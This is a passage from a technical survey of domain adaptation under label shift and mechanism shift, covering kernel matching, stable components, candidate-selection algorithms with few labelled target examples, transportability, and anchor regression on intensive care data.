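The confusion matrix needs a finite list of labels. For a continuous label, such as the position of an object in an image, the analyst can instead give each source example a weight that depends only on its label, and choose the weights to make the source features match the target features. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2013) does this with kernels.

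A kernel measures how similar two examples are. Averaging these similarities within and between two datasets gives a distance between their distributions, called the maximum mean discrepancy. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The method chooses the weights that minimise this distance, without estimating either distribution.

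The thermometer example shows why matching averages is not enough. The source temperatures were evenly spread from 0 to 10 and the target temperatures from 4 to 6, so the average reading is 5 in both rooms. Kernel matching also compares the spread and shape of the readings. Giving weight only to source cases with temperatures from 4 to 6 reproduces the target readings.

The 2013 paper presents the method as suitable for data with many features, but Lipton and colleagues argue that kernel methods perform poorly on such data and scale badly to large datasets. A kernel method may have to compare every pair of examples, or about 50 million pairs for 10,000 examples, while the confusion matrix uses only one prediction per image. Statisticians are still refining methods for strict label shift. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025), for instance, studies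 how to use the labelled source data and unlabelled target data as efficiently as possible.

### When the mechanism can change too

If P(Y) and P(X | Y) can both change freely, unlabelled data cannot determine either. In the example where the classifier flags 34% of target patients, it might now flag 34% of the sick and 34% of the healthy, in which case any prevalence would fit the data.

The problem remains even if the mechanism can change only by a constant. In the earlier by-product example, higher blood levels could mean that the patients are sicker or that the machine reads too high. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2021) gives a similar example, in which the unlabelled data fit either explanation or a mixture of the two.

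Any solution therefore has to assume some limit on how the mechanism changes. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* assumes that, within each class, the target features are a shifted and rescaled version of the source features. The method transforms and reweights the source examples until the distribution of their features matches the target's, then trains a classifier on them.

For example, suppose an antibody level is normally distributed around 2 in healthy patients and around 8 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The source classifier uses a threshold of 5. In the target, 70% of patients have levels clustered around 5 and 30% have levels clustered around 11. The old threshold would flag half of the lower cluster as sick. If the new machine reads 3 too high for everyone, the prevalence is 30% and the threshold should be about 8.

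But the assumption also allows the healthy group to have moved from 2 to 11 and the sick group from 8 to 5, which would make the prevalence 70%. Both explanations fit because any normal distribution is a shifted and rescaled version of any other. The analyst can tell which group is which only if their distributions have different shapes, for example if only the sick group has a long upper tail, or if the analyst assumes that large changes are less likely than small ones.

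Zhang and colleagues (2015) say that the target mechanism is generally identifiable under the location-scale assumption, but that the assumption may be too restrictive. They note that the 2013 method performed much better than all the alternatives at classifying satellite images, where light and soil moisture vary between places and dates.

The assumption is less restrictive if it only has to hold for some combinations of features. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, look for combinations whose distribution given the label is stable after shifting and rescaling. For instance, two satellite sensors may both give higher readings on sunny days, so that neither reading is stable for a given crop, but the difference between them may be. The method matches the distribution of these combinations across domains while estimating the new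 label frequencies.

The classes must still be distinguishable after the permitted changes, as in the antibody example. Gong and colleagues report that the method was effective on synthetic and real data. It needs only one source domain, but Chen and Bühlmann point out that learning stable combinations from a single source requires assumptions that are hard to check.

### Combining the mechanisms of several sources

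Several source domains can show how the mechanism tends to vary, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a form for the change. Zhang and colleagues assume that, within each class c, the target's feature distribution is a weighted combination of those in the sources. The weights α_ic for source i can differ between classes but must add up to 1 within each. The target's feature distribution is then

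P*(X) = Σ_c P*(c) Σ_i α_ic P_i(X | c)

Kernel matching finds the weights and the class frequencies together. In the following example, two source hospitals use different versions of a test with four possible results:

| Patients | None | Faint | Clear | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, hospital 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy, hospital 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Sick, hospital 1 | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
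| Sick, hospital 2 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| All target patients | 42% | 28% | 18% | 12% |

The last row is a combination of the others only with weights of 30%, 30%, 10% and 30%, in that order. The prevalence in the target is therefore 10% + 30% = 40%, and two thirds of patients with a clear result are sick. An analyst who assumed that the target used hospital 1's version of the test would estimate the prevalence from the strong results as 12/60 = 20%. Assuming hospital 2's version would give 60%.

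The identifiability condition is that no combination of one class's source distributions can be reproduced by combining those of the other classes. Sources may still resemble each other within a class. If healthy patients had the same distribution of results at both hospitals, nobody could tell how much weight to give each hospital for those patients, but the prevalence could still be determined. A yes-or-no test could not satisfy the condition in this example because its two possible results give too few equations.

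The number of sources needed depends on how many independent ways the mechanism can vary. In a simulation where every class was a changing mixture of three fixed distributions, three sources were enough, and the method correctly found that a fourth and fifth added nothing new.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on product reviews and on four collections of photographs, using each collection in turn as the target. The table compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the pooled sources, and with the formula for strict label shift that weights each source by how common the features are there:

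| Target | Pooled sources | Strict label shift | Combined mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 48.4% | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Amazon photographs | 51.9% | 53.5% | 52.1% |
| Caltech photographs | 43.5% | 44.9% | 43.3% |
| High-resolution camera | 49.7% | 58.0% | 62.4% |
| Webcam | 57.0% | 62.4% | 62.7% |

The method clearly outperformed pooling on the two camera collections but made almost no difference on the other two. The reviews were a favourable test because the researchers sampled the target from the source domains, which guaranteed that the target was a combination of them.

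### Small departures from label shift

Another approach keeps label shift as an approximation. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) notes that strict label shift is often too strong an assumption for hospitals, because their equipment differs. It uses a definition of relaxed label shift from 2023, which limits the distance D between the source and target features within each class:

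max_y D(P(X | y), P*(X | y)) ≤ ε

With this limit, the estimated prevalence becomes a range. If ε is 0.1 and D is the largest possible difference in the probability of any event, the classifier's two flagging rates can each change by at most 10 percentage points. It flags between 80% and 100% of sick patients and between 10% and 30% of healthy ones. When it flags 34% of target patients, the prevalence can be anywhere from 6% to 34%. This range excludes the true prevalence of 35% in the example with the older X-ray machine, because the change there was three times the limit.

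The size of ε is hard to judge in practice. In the 2025 paper, the researchers considered testing their method on two versions of a standard image collection, gathered at different times. The two versions appeared to differ too much for ε to be small, so the researchers altered test images to control the size of the change.

*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the label's frequency to change differently for different values of some features Z, provided that the remaining features keep the same distribution given Z and the label. Suppose a disease spreads mainly among the old. If the original classifier flags 90% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in both age groups, and it flags 34% of the young and 62% of the old overall, the prevalence is 20% among the young and 60% among the old. If there are equal numbers of young and old people, a single correction for the whole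 population would use a prevalence of 40% for both groups.

*Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) points out that allowing both P(Y) and P(X | Y) to change makes identifiability a serious problem. It instead allows a fraction of the source domains to be corrupted in any way. This protects against a few corrupted sources, but not against a target domain with its own P(X | Y).

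### When matching features across domains works

Many neural adaptation methods look for features with the same distribution in both domains, without estimating how the label or the mechanism has changed. Chen and Bühlmann studied when this works in linear SCMs where the domains differ by constants added to some variables. Their simplest matching method fits a linear predictor to the source data while requiring its average prediction to be the same in both domains.

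In medical terms, one of their examples has two laboratory readings of a disease's severity Y and a third reading from a blank sample:

```
X1 := Y + s + N1
X2 := Y + s + N2
X3 := s + N3
```

The machine's offset s is 1 in the source and −1 in the target. The best source predictor ignores X3 and gives predictions that are far too low in the target. Matching forces the three coefficients to add up to zero, so the offset cancels. The resulting predictor, (2X1 + 2X2 − 4X3)/7, works equally well in both domains.

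The same method did badly in two other examples. The table gives the mean squared error in the target:

| Situation | Source predictor | Matched predictor | Best linear predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes features, and only the features' mechanisms shift | 2.60 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Label causes features, and the label shifts too | 0.20 | 4.07 | 0.04 |
| Features cause label, and the features shift | 0.20 | 16.33 | 0.20 |

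In the last row, the label is the sum of two features that each fall by 2, so its average falls by 4. Matching keeps the average prediction the same, so the predictor is wrong by 4 on average. The source predictor was already the best possible, in line with the principle that unlabelled data do not help to estimate P(Y | X) in causal prediction.

In the middle row, severity and the machine's offset both fall by 2. One reading rises with severity, so its average falls by 4. The other falls with severity, so the two changes cancel and its average stays the same. Matching therefore keeps only the second reading, although its relation to severity has changed. The resulting predictor misses the fall in severity completely.

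Chen and Bühlmann proved that if the label causes the features and the label's distribution stays the same, the matched predictor has the same error in the source and the target, however large the offsets are. An analyst can therefore measure the target error without target labels. The source predictor's error grows with the square of the offset. In simulations with 10 features, matching did better in at least 97 of 100 randomly generated models. But if the label's average also changes, the matched predictor's error increases by the square of that change.

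The method also has to match a property that differs between the domains. If the domains differ only in the variance of the noise, matching averages has no effect, and the analyst needs to match variances or whole distributions.

### Using stable components to separate the two changes

Matching can still work when the label shifts if some feature, or combination of features, has the same distribution given the label in every domain. Chen and Bühlmann call this a conditionally invariant component. Suppose a symptom score equals severity plus noise that has the same distribution in every domain. If the average symptom score falls by 2 in the target and the average laboratory reading falls by 4, the change in severity explains 2 of the 4, and the other 2 must come from the machine.

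The method first compares several labelled sources to find stable components and combines them into a substitute for the label. It then removes the label's estimated effect from the other features before matching them. Using only the stable components would be safer but discard the information in the other features.

The error still depends somewhat on the label shift, because the substitute is imperfect. Suppose the matched features would reduce the prediction error to a fifth of the label's variance if there were no label shift. Under the formula, a label shift of 2 then adds 4/25 = 0.16 to the error, while ordinary matching would add 4. The guarantee requires any shift in the features' mechanisms in the target to be a combination of shifts already seen between the sources.

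Chen and Bühlmann compared this method with regression on the pooled sources in simulations with 20 features and 14 source domains. They generated 100 random models for each situation:

| Situation | Models where the method beat pooling |
|---|---|
| Label causes all the features, and some are stable | About 95 |
| Label causes all the features, and none is stable | 64 |
| Some features are causes of the label and others are effects | 64 |
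| The same, but the analyst knows which features are causes | 96 |

In the last situation, the method first uses regression to remove the influence of the causes from the label and its effects, which leaves an anticausal problem. A little causal knowledge helps a lot here, even if the analyst doesn't know the whole graph. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that the general problem with both causes and effects is still open when the analyst lacks this knowledge.

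### When matched features swap the classes

Zhao and colleagues' example with labels in opposite halves showed that perfectly matched features can indicate opposite labels in the two domains. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a label-flipping feature as one whose correlation with a class is positive in one domain and negative in the other.

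Suppose half of the patients in each domain are sick. A binary feature F agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time in the source but 5% of the time in the target. Another feature, G, agrees with it 90% of the time in both. Each feature equals 1 in half of the cases in both domains, so each feature's distribution matches perfectly across domains. A method that minimises source error will choose F, and its target error will be 95%.

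The stable feature can reveal this failure without target labels. If F and G make independent errors given the diagnosis, they disagree in 14% of source cases and 86% of target cases. Wu and colleagues proved that, when label frequencies are the same in source and target, the change in a classifier's error differs from the change in its disagreement with a stable classifier by at most twice the stable classifier's source error. Disagreement rises by 72 percentage points here, and twice G's source error is 20%, so F's target error is at least 5% + 72% − 20% = 57%, which is enough to reject F.

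The bound is less informative when the stable classifier is inaccurate. Wu and colleagues suggest applying it only to cases where that classifier is confident. In their experiments this gave a better estimate of the target error, but it leaves the other cases unchecked.

They also use stable components to prevent the swap, with a method called JointDIP that matches the joint distribution of the new features and the stable components across source and target. F and G agree in 86% of source cases and 14% of target cases, so their joint distribution doesn't match, and JointDIP rejects F.

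The confusion-matrix correction can also be fixed by using a classifier based only on stable components. In the example with the older X-ray machine, suppose a second classifier uses only features that the machine doesn't affect, and flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in both hospitals. If it flags 34.5% of target patients, the estimated prevalence is (0.345 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.35, which is correct. Finding such features requires several labelled sources and the usual assumption that the features remain stable in the target.

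### Learning stable and unstable representations

Images mix stable and unstable features together instead of storing them in separate columns. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, train a neural network to separate them. In a photograph of an animal, the label Y might be "cow" or "camel", and a hidden variable Z might be the background. Both affect the image. Another hidden variable U, such as the country the photograph comes from, affects both the animal and the background.

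Jiang and Veitch assume that only the distribution of U changes between domains. For example, cows may stand on grass more often in one domain than in another, but they look the same in both. Predicting from the causes of the label would be useless here, because none of the image features causes it. Their assumption rules out arbitrary changes to the features, so a predictor can use effects of the label that are stable across domains.

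The predictor has two parts:

f(X) = g(X) + M h(X)

Here g should depend only on parts of the image that the background doesn't affect, such as the animal's shape, and h should describe the parts that it does affect. The matrix M differs between domains. In a domain where grass appears behind 90% of cows and 10% of camels, seeing grass multiplies the odds of "cow" by 9, so M should add log 9 to the score. In a domain where grass is equally common behind both animals, M should add nothing.

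Nobody observes Z, so the network needs another way to tell the two parts apart. Jiang and Veitch proved that if g and h separate the image correctly, they are independent given the label. Among photographs of cows, for example, the animal's shape should give no information about the background. During training, Jiang and Veitch penalise a simple measure of dependence between g and h within each class, and require the combined predictor to work well in every source domain.

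These conditions don't guarantee the right separation, because several pairs of g and h may satisfy them and the penalty detects only some kinds of dependence. The causal model also assumes that the animal's shape does not affect the parts of the image that depend on the background. This assumption could fail if, say, a larger animal hides more of the grass.

The stable part g can make predictions immediately in a new domain. To use the background as well, Jiang and Veitch adjust only the network's final linear layer, using a few labelled target examples.

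## How far a few labelled target examples can replace causal knowledge

In the skin cancer example, the graph and the source data could not show whether the second group of symptoms was safe to use. An analyst who also has a few labelled target patients can train two predictors on the source data, one with those symptoms and one without, and compare their errors on the target patients.

The source data are useful only if they lead to a better predictor than training on the target data alone. Kostin and colleagues worked out when partial causal knowledge makes this possible for linear predictors judged by mean squared error.

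### From causal uncertainty to a list of candidates

Their main example has two causes of the label and two effects, and every noise term has variance 1:

```
X1 := N1 + t
X2 := N2 + t
Y  := X1 + X2 + N_Y
X3 := Y + N3 + t
X4 := Y + N4
```

The offset t is 0 in the source and positive in the target, so the shift set contains X1, X2 and X3. If the analyst knows the graph and the shift set, the best invariant feature set is the stable blanket, which here is X1, X2 and X4.

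An analyst who is unsure of the graph or the shift set can go through every combination that seems possible. For each one, the analyst finds the invariant sets to which no feature can be added without losing invariance, and puts them all on one list. If the true graph and shift set are among the possibilities, the list contains the most accurate invariant set. The length of the list depends on what the analyst knows:

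| Causal knowledge | Candidate feature sets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and shift set | X1, X2, X4 | 1 |
| Graph only | X1 and X2, with X3, X4, both or neither | 4 |
| Two source domains that differ only in X1, but no graph | Every set that contains X1 | 8 |
| None | Every set | 16 |

In the third row, the analyst keeps each set of features whose relation to the label is the same in both source domains, as in invariant causal prediction. In every row, the analyst then trains one predictor per set on the source data. Kostin and colleagues always add the set of all features, because a predictor that uses every feature may be the most accurate if the shift is small.

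Causal knowledge cannot always shorten the list this much. Suppose the list must contain the best source-trained predictor for every target the analyst considers possible, whether the shift is small or large. Kostin and colleagues proved that for some linear models this requires all 2^d subsets of the d features, even when the analyst knows the graph and the shift set. In another of their cases, all but one of the features cause the label and only one mechanism shifts, yet with ten features the list must still include at least 513 of the 1,024 subsets.

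### The adaptation algorithm

The obvious way to use the target labels is to pick the candidate with the lowest error on them. With few examples and many candidates, a poor candidate can easily come out on top by luck. All the candidates may also be poor, in which case even the best of them shows negative transfer. The algorithm of Kostin and colleagues deals with both problems:

1. Split the target examples into two halves, and train a target-only predictor on one half.
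2. Discard every candidate whose predictions on target inputs are too far from those of the target-only predictor. If no candidate survives, return the target-only predictor.
3. On the other half, combine the surviving candidates into a single aggregate predictor that gives more weight to those with lower errors.
4. Discard every candidate whose predictions are too far from the aggregate's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until step 4 discards nothing, and return the aggregate. If step 4 would discard every candidate, return the one closest to the aggregate.

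With n target examples, the tolerance in step 2 is proportional to d/n, the usual excess risk of linear regression trained on the target alone. A candidate that passes this step is therefore not much worse than the target-only predictor. The tolerance in step 4 is proportional to log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates left, so it gets smaller as M decreases.

A common way to aggregate candidates is to weight each one in proportion to exp(−nR/β), where R is its average squared error on the n examples and β is a constant. Suppose n is 8 and β is 2. If two candidates have errors of 0.5 and 1.5, the better one gets 98% of the weight. If the errors are 0.5 and 0.6, it gets 60%.

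Combining predictors works better than choosing one because averaging cancels some of their errors. If one predictor is always 1 too high and another is always 1 too low, each has a squared error of 1, but their average is exactly right. In general, the squared error of the average of two predictors is the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between their predictions. When two predictors have similar errors but disagree strongly, it is hard to tell which is better, but their average has a lower error than either.

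This changes how fast the guarantee improves with more data. With M candidates and n examples, if the learner picks the candidate with the lowest error, the gap from the best candidate is of order √(log(M)/n). With a good aggregate, the gap is of order log(M)/n. For 16 candidates and 100 examples, these are 0.17 and 0.03, ignoring constants.

### How many target examples the choice takes

Kostin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the algorithm's excess risk is at most the smaller of two quantities. Leaving out a term for the confidence level, they are:

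```
C d / n
e + m + 3r
```

C is a constant, so the top line is the usual guarantee for target-only learning, and the algorithm can never do much worse than that. In the bottom line, e is the excess risk of the best candidate, and r is the error from having limited source data. This error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of source examples, and it is larger when the source and target feature distributions are very different.

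The remaining term, m, is the largest risk margin among the candidates that the algorithm cannot yet rule out, where a candidate's risk margin is the gap between its target risk and that of the best candidate. If source data are plentiful and the best candidate has a small excess risk, the algorithm needs about log(M)/Δ target examples to rule out a candidate with margin Δ. Once it has ruled out all the inferior candidates, m is zero and the algorithm does as well as the best candidate.

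The number of target examples needed depends much more on the margin than on the number of candidates. Ignoring constants, 16 candidates with margins of at least 0.5 require about 6 target examples. If the smallest margin is 0.05, they require about 55, and increasing the list to 1,024 candidates at that margin raises this only to about 139. M counts only the candidates that remain after the comparison with the target-only predictor, which may be a small part of the original list.

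The theorem also requires a minimum number of target examples, of order d log d for d features, because the algorithm has to measure how far apart two predictors are on target inputs. Again ignoring constants, this is about 23 examples for 10 features and 460 for 100. The minimum doesn't depend on the accuracy the analyst wants, whereas target-only regression with 10 features needs about 1,000 examples to reach an excess risk of 0.01. If one candidate is already that accurate and the others are much worse, a few dozen examples might be enough to find it.

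For two candidates, no method can improve on this dependence on the margin, even with unlimited source data. Kostin and colleagues proved that if n is less than some constant divided by Δ, any rule that picks one of the two candidates will, for some pair of domains, pick the worse one with at least a fixed probability. A method that may return any predictor, including a mixture, still has an excess risk of at least Δ/8 in some cases.

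A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the labels have noise with variance 1, and two candidates predict 0 and 0.1 for everybody. One of them is correct, so the margin is 0.1² = 0.01. With 25 target examples, the average label has a standard error of 0.2, twice the difference between the candidates. Reducing the standard error to 0.1, the same size as the difference, takes 1/0.01 = 100 examples. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the factor log(M) is necessary when there are more candidates.

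An analyst usually doesn't know the margins in advance, so they can't use the theorem to work out how many patients to label. But the margin is exactly the accuracy lost by using the wrong candidate, so a mistake does little harm when the margin is small.

### When causal knowledge helps

The linear example shows how the margins depend on the size of the shift. The table gives the target errors of four predictors trained on the source:

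| Features | Target error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 27.00 |
| X1, X2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X1, X2, X4 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 3.11 |

The predictor with all four features is the most accurate until t reaches √1.5, or about 1.22. An analyst who knows the graph and the shift set but not the size of the shift therefore still has two predictors to choose between. The margin between them is 0.06 at t = 1 and 2.6 at t = 5, so a large shift is much easier to detect from a few labels.

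Invariant causal prediction fails badly in this example if the two source domains differ only in the average of X1. All eight sets that contain X1 pass the test, and X1 is the only feature they share, so the procedure returns X1 alone. X1 is a cause of the label, but the other cause shifts in the target, and a predictor that ignores it has an error of 2 + t². Invariant risk minimisation and group distributionally robust optimisation do no better than ordinary training here, because the predictor with all four features is already invariant across the two sources. The eight sets include the best invariant one, so it is better to keep all eight until target labels are available than to take their intersection.

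Kostin and colleagues ran their algorithm 3,000 times with 4 and with 8 labelled target examples. They compared three lists of feature sets. The list for full causal knowledge had the stable set and the set of all features, the list for partial knowledge had the eight sets that contain X1, and the list for no causal knowledge had all 16 sets.

| Size of the shift | 4 target examples | 8 target examples |
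|---|---|---|
| Small | All three lists do about as well as the predictor with all features | The same |
| Medium | Error rises above 1/2, and tends to be higher for longer lists | Error is much closer to 1/2 for all three lists |
| Large | Error falls to 1/2 for all three lists | The same |

Full causal knowledge was most valuable for medium shifts, which were large enough to do harm but too small to detect from four examples. When the shift was large, four labelled examples without causal knowledge gave the same result as knowing the full graph and shift set. The theorem does not guarantee this. With four features, d log d is 5.5 before constants, which is already more than the number of examples, and half the sample is only two examples, too few to determine the four coefficients of the target-only predictor.

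The same pattern holds for other linear SCMs without hidden confounders in which the domains differ by amounts added to some variables. Apart from coincidences, the error of an invariant set stays the same and the error of every other set grows with t². About log(M)/t² target examples are enough to reject the unstable sets, provided n also exceeds the minimum. However, this result guarantees only the accuracy of the worst invariant set on the list. In the example, both {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4} are stable, and the gap of 1/2 between their errors does not grow with the shift. Causal knowledge still helps by removing overly cautious candidates from the list.

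### Tests on physical and biological data

One test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a controllable lamp, two polarising filters and several light sensors. Its causal structure is known from the physics of the device. The researchers predicted one sensor's reading from other variables, using three source domains of 10,000 measurements each. In the target domain, they changed a setting, which caused a strong shift. The candidate feature sets were those that invariant causal prediction had accepted across the three sources.

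The predictor trained on the pooled sources had the highest target error. Anchor regression, which penalises a predictor if its average error differs between domains, had the second highest, and the intersection that invariant causal prediction returns had the third highest. The new algorithm had a low error with few target labels. With more labels, it also did better than picking the candidate with the lowest target error.

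In another test, the task was to estimate the lamp's brightness from images taken inside the same tunnel, using features produced by CLIP, a pretrained image model. Sets of CLIP features have no obvious causal meaning, so the researchers built 21 candidates by applying three training methods to every combination of three source domains. When trained on all the sources, the three methods gave similar predictors with high target errors. Picking the candidate with the lowest error led to negative transfer. The new algorithm avoided it, moving from the best candidate to the target-only predictor as the number of labels grew.

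The gene expression test started with no usable causal knowledge. The task was to predict the activity of one gene in a cell from that of nine others. The domains were untreated cells and cells with one gene experimentally suppressed. Invariant causal prediction rejected every feature set, probably because many unmeasured genes act as hidden confounders, so the candidates were all 512 subsets of the nine genes. The number of labelled target cells ranged from 5 to 60.

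Kostin and colleagues present these tests as support for their theory. The gene test is weaker evidence that causal knowledge helps, because its candidate list contained no causal knowledge and only 62 cells were left for measuring the target error. The researchers also had to set the algorithm's tolerances from a rough estimate of the noise, which worked best in practice but may not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

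### Reusing a mechanism when no feature set is stable

A list of feature sets is useful only if at least one of the source-trained predictors works in the target. In *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim study cases where none does. One is the earlier digit example, in which the label is a noisy version of X₁ − X₂ in the source and of X₃ − X₂ in the target. The noise is 0 in 91% of cases and takes each of the other nine values in 1%.

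A learner may know that the two domains share a mechanism, and know its inputs and their order. It can then use source data to build a table of the label's distribution for each of the 100 pairs of digits. In the target, it looks up (X₃, X₂) instead of (X₁, X₂). Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call this module transportability.

Without this knowledge, the learner can try every choice of zero to three digits as source inputs and the same number as target inputs, in every order. With two digits, each domain has 6 ordered pairs, which gives 36 ways to match them and pool the data, and training on target data alone adds 6 more predictors. Across all numbers of inputs, there are at most 98 predictors, and the learner picks the one with the lowest error on held-out target examples.

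Few examples are enough here because the correct predictor is much more accurate than the others. If the digits are independent and uniformly distributed, its best guess is right 91% of the time. A predictor that reverses the two inputs is right only 19% of the time, and one that still uses X₁ and X₂ is right 10% of the time. The number of predictors also depends only on the number of variables, so it would still be 98 if each variable had a thousand possible values. A table listing the label for every pair of values, however, would grow from 100 rows to a million.

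### Combining several mechanisms

Sometimes predicting the target label takes a sequence of source mechanisms rather than a single one. Suppose the label is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeatedly replacing the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. Starting from 9 and 6, it produces 6 and 3, then 3 and 0, so the answer is 3. If the source data contain examples of maxima, minima and remainders, a learner can learn each operation from them and chain the operations in the target.

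Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call this circuit transportability. In place of a shift set, the learner needs to know which steps in the target use the same mechanism as which variables in the source. It also needs both causal graphs. Suppose the target prediction takes s steps, and k of them use mechanisms that also occur in the source. Leaving out constants, the excess risk is then at most

k v^(c+1) / (ε²N) + (s − k) v^(c+1) / (εn)

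Here v is the number of values each variable can take, c is the largest number of direct causes any variable has, and N and n are the numbers of source and target examples. Every combination of values must have a probability above ε. Each shared mechanism adds an error that shrinks as source data accumulate, but each new mechanism adds an error that shrinks only with target data, so even one new mechanism makes adaptation slow.

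This formula shows how the error falls but is too loose to choose a sample size with. In the subtraction example with uniform digits, ε is at most 0.00001, so even with 50,000 source examples the bound is about 200 million. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim acknowledge that the dependence on ε could be improved.

If the learner knows neither the graphs nor the matching mechanisms, it can again build a predictor for every possibility and choose among them with held-out target data. For a target with T variables, this adds an error of order

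√(T³ log T / n)

The cube comes from the number of possible structures, whose logarithm grows roughly as T³. By this bound, a target with 10 variables needs about 26 times as many labelled examples as one with 4. The learner picks one predictor instead of averaging several, so its guarantee has the slower square-root rate that Kostin and colleagues avoid.

When the structure is unknown, the number of labelled target examples needed therefore depends on how short a chain of source mechanisms can be. If the source contains subtraction but not remainders, computing a GCD for numbers up to about 1,000 may require a chain of 3,000 variables. With remainders, 30 are enough. A source with more useful operations can thus reduce the number of target examples needed for the same task.

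### Experiments with composed mechanisms

In simulations with randomly generated mechanisms, the search matched the method that was given the structure after about 5 target examples if the data included the intermediate steps. In simpler targets with no intermediate steps, it took about 15. When the last step in the target was a multiplication, which never occurred in the source, the search performed about the same as target-only learning, while methods that pooled the source and target data did much worse.

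Jalaldoust and Bareinboim then used Euclid's algorithm as the target, with digits from 0 to 9. The source had 50,000 records of 15 variables, including two examples each of maximum, minimum and remainder. None of these variables was a greatest common divisor, which is what Euclid's algorithm computes. Each target record contained the two starting numbers, every intermediate result from five rounds of the algorithm, and the final answer. Each operation had a 10% chance of producing a random digit.

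The search came close to the informed method after about 20 target examples. The researchers measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed answer, in units called nats. A predictor that is 0.1 nats worse typically gives that answer about 10% less probability. With 1,000 target examples, the gaps from the informed method were:

| Method | Gap in nats |
|---|---|
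| Search without the graphs | At most 0.02 |
| Target data only | 0.13 |
| Pooled data, with the domain recorded | 0.22 |
| Pooled data, without the domain | 0.65 |

With this much data, the search's best guess was the correct GCD about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for target-only learning. The task was easier than learning the GCD from questions and answers alone, because the learner saw all the intermediate numbers in the right order. It still had to discover which operation and inputs produced each number.

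Another simulation compared missing causal knowledge with wrong causal knowledge. The researchers gave the informed method 100 target examples and corrupted its information about which mechanisms match. Its error rose from 0.74 nats when the information was correct to 2.85 when every entry was wrong, which was worse than pooling the data. The search doesn't use this information, and its error stayed close to 0.74. An analyst who has labelled target data but doubts the causal model may therefore do better to treat the model as one candidate among many than to rely on it.

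### Limits of the search

The theory covers only discrete variables and requires every combination of values to be possible, which excludes rules without exceptions. The exact search also quickly becomes too large, since there are about 52 trillion ways to sort 20 variables into groups that share a mechanism, even before considering the graphs. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose a neural network that learns the groups and the inputs by gradual adjustment. In the GCD experiment with 1,000 target examples, the network's error was about midway between that of the exact search and that of learning from the target examples alone. They have not proved that training finds the same solution as the exact search.

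The main results also assume no hidden confounders. If there are any, P(Y | X) can change even if only the mechanism of X differs, as in the earlier case of a single confounded feature. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the probability that Y = 1 given X = 1 is about 6% in the source and 34% in the target.

Source data may still limit the possible values of such a probability, but this advantage disappears as target labels accumulate. Suppose the graph and source data imply that the probability is between 20% and 60%. An estimate from ten target patients with X = 1 would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the limits would be useful. With 1,000 such patients, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the limits would add almost nothing. By contrast, when a mechanism transfers completely, a large source sample can be as good as an equally large target sample.

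### What target patients add in intensive care

Researchers rarely have a known causal graph or a short list of mechanisms for real hospitals. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) measured how much target data helps, using records from 400,000 patients in nine intensive care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They predicted kidney injury, circulatory failure and the blood levels of creatinine and lactate, which are signs of these conditions.

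Their method requires labelled data from several domains but no causal graph. Anchor regression chooses the linear predictor that minimises

Σ_h [ Σ_i r_hi² + (γ − 1) n_h r̄_h² ]

where r_hi is the error for observation i in database h, n_h is the number of observations there, and r̄_h is their average error. If γ is 1, this is ordinary regression. With a larger γ, the method avoids predictors that are systematically too high in some databases and too low in others. For example, if 100 observations have an average error of 0.5, setting γ to 4 adds a penalty of 75. Under a linear causal model, this protects against shifts in the same directions as those between the sources, but larger. The researchers also developed a version that uses decision trees, which has no such guarantee.

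Without any target data, the penalty reduced the mean squared error for creatinine by about 1% to 3% in some databases and made little difference in others. To judge whether these small gains matter, Londschien and colleagues calculated how many patients a model trained only on target patients would need to be as accurate. In several databases, the penalty roughly doubled this number.

They then adapted the source models to each target. For the linear model, they minimised the error on the target patients plus a penalty for moving the coefficients away from their source values. For the tree model, they kept each tree's branching rules and updated only the numbers at the ends of the branches. Each new number was a weighted average of the source value and the value that best fitted the target patients.

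The best strategy depended on the number of target patients. With very few, the unadapted source model was best, because adapting it to so little data made it worse. With more, the adapted model was best, until there were enough target patients that training on them alone worked better.

The researchers treated six databases of mostly adult patients as their core. For five of these, the source data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 target patients, and they stopped helping at around 10,000 to 50,000 target patients. For predicting creatinine or lactate at a Chinese children's hospital, the source data were only as useful as data from about 100 target patients. Each patient there had about 2 creatinine or 10 lactate measurements on average, so 100 patients provide hundreds of labels, far more than the handful in the linear example. The models also had between 100 and 200 features.

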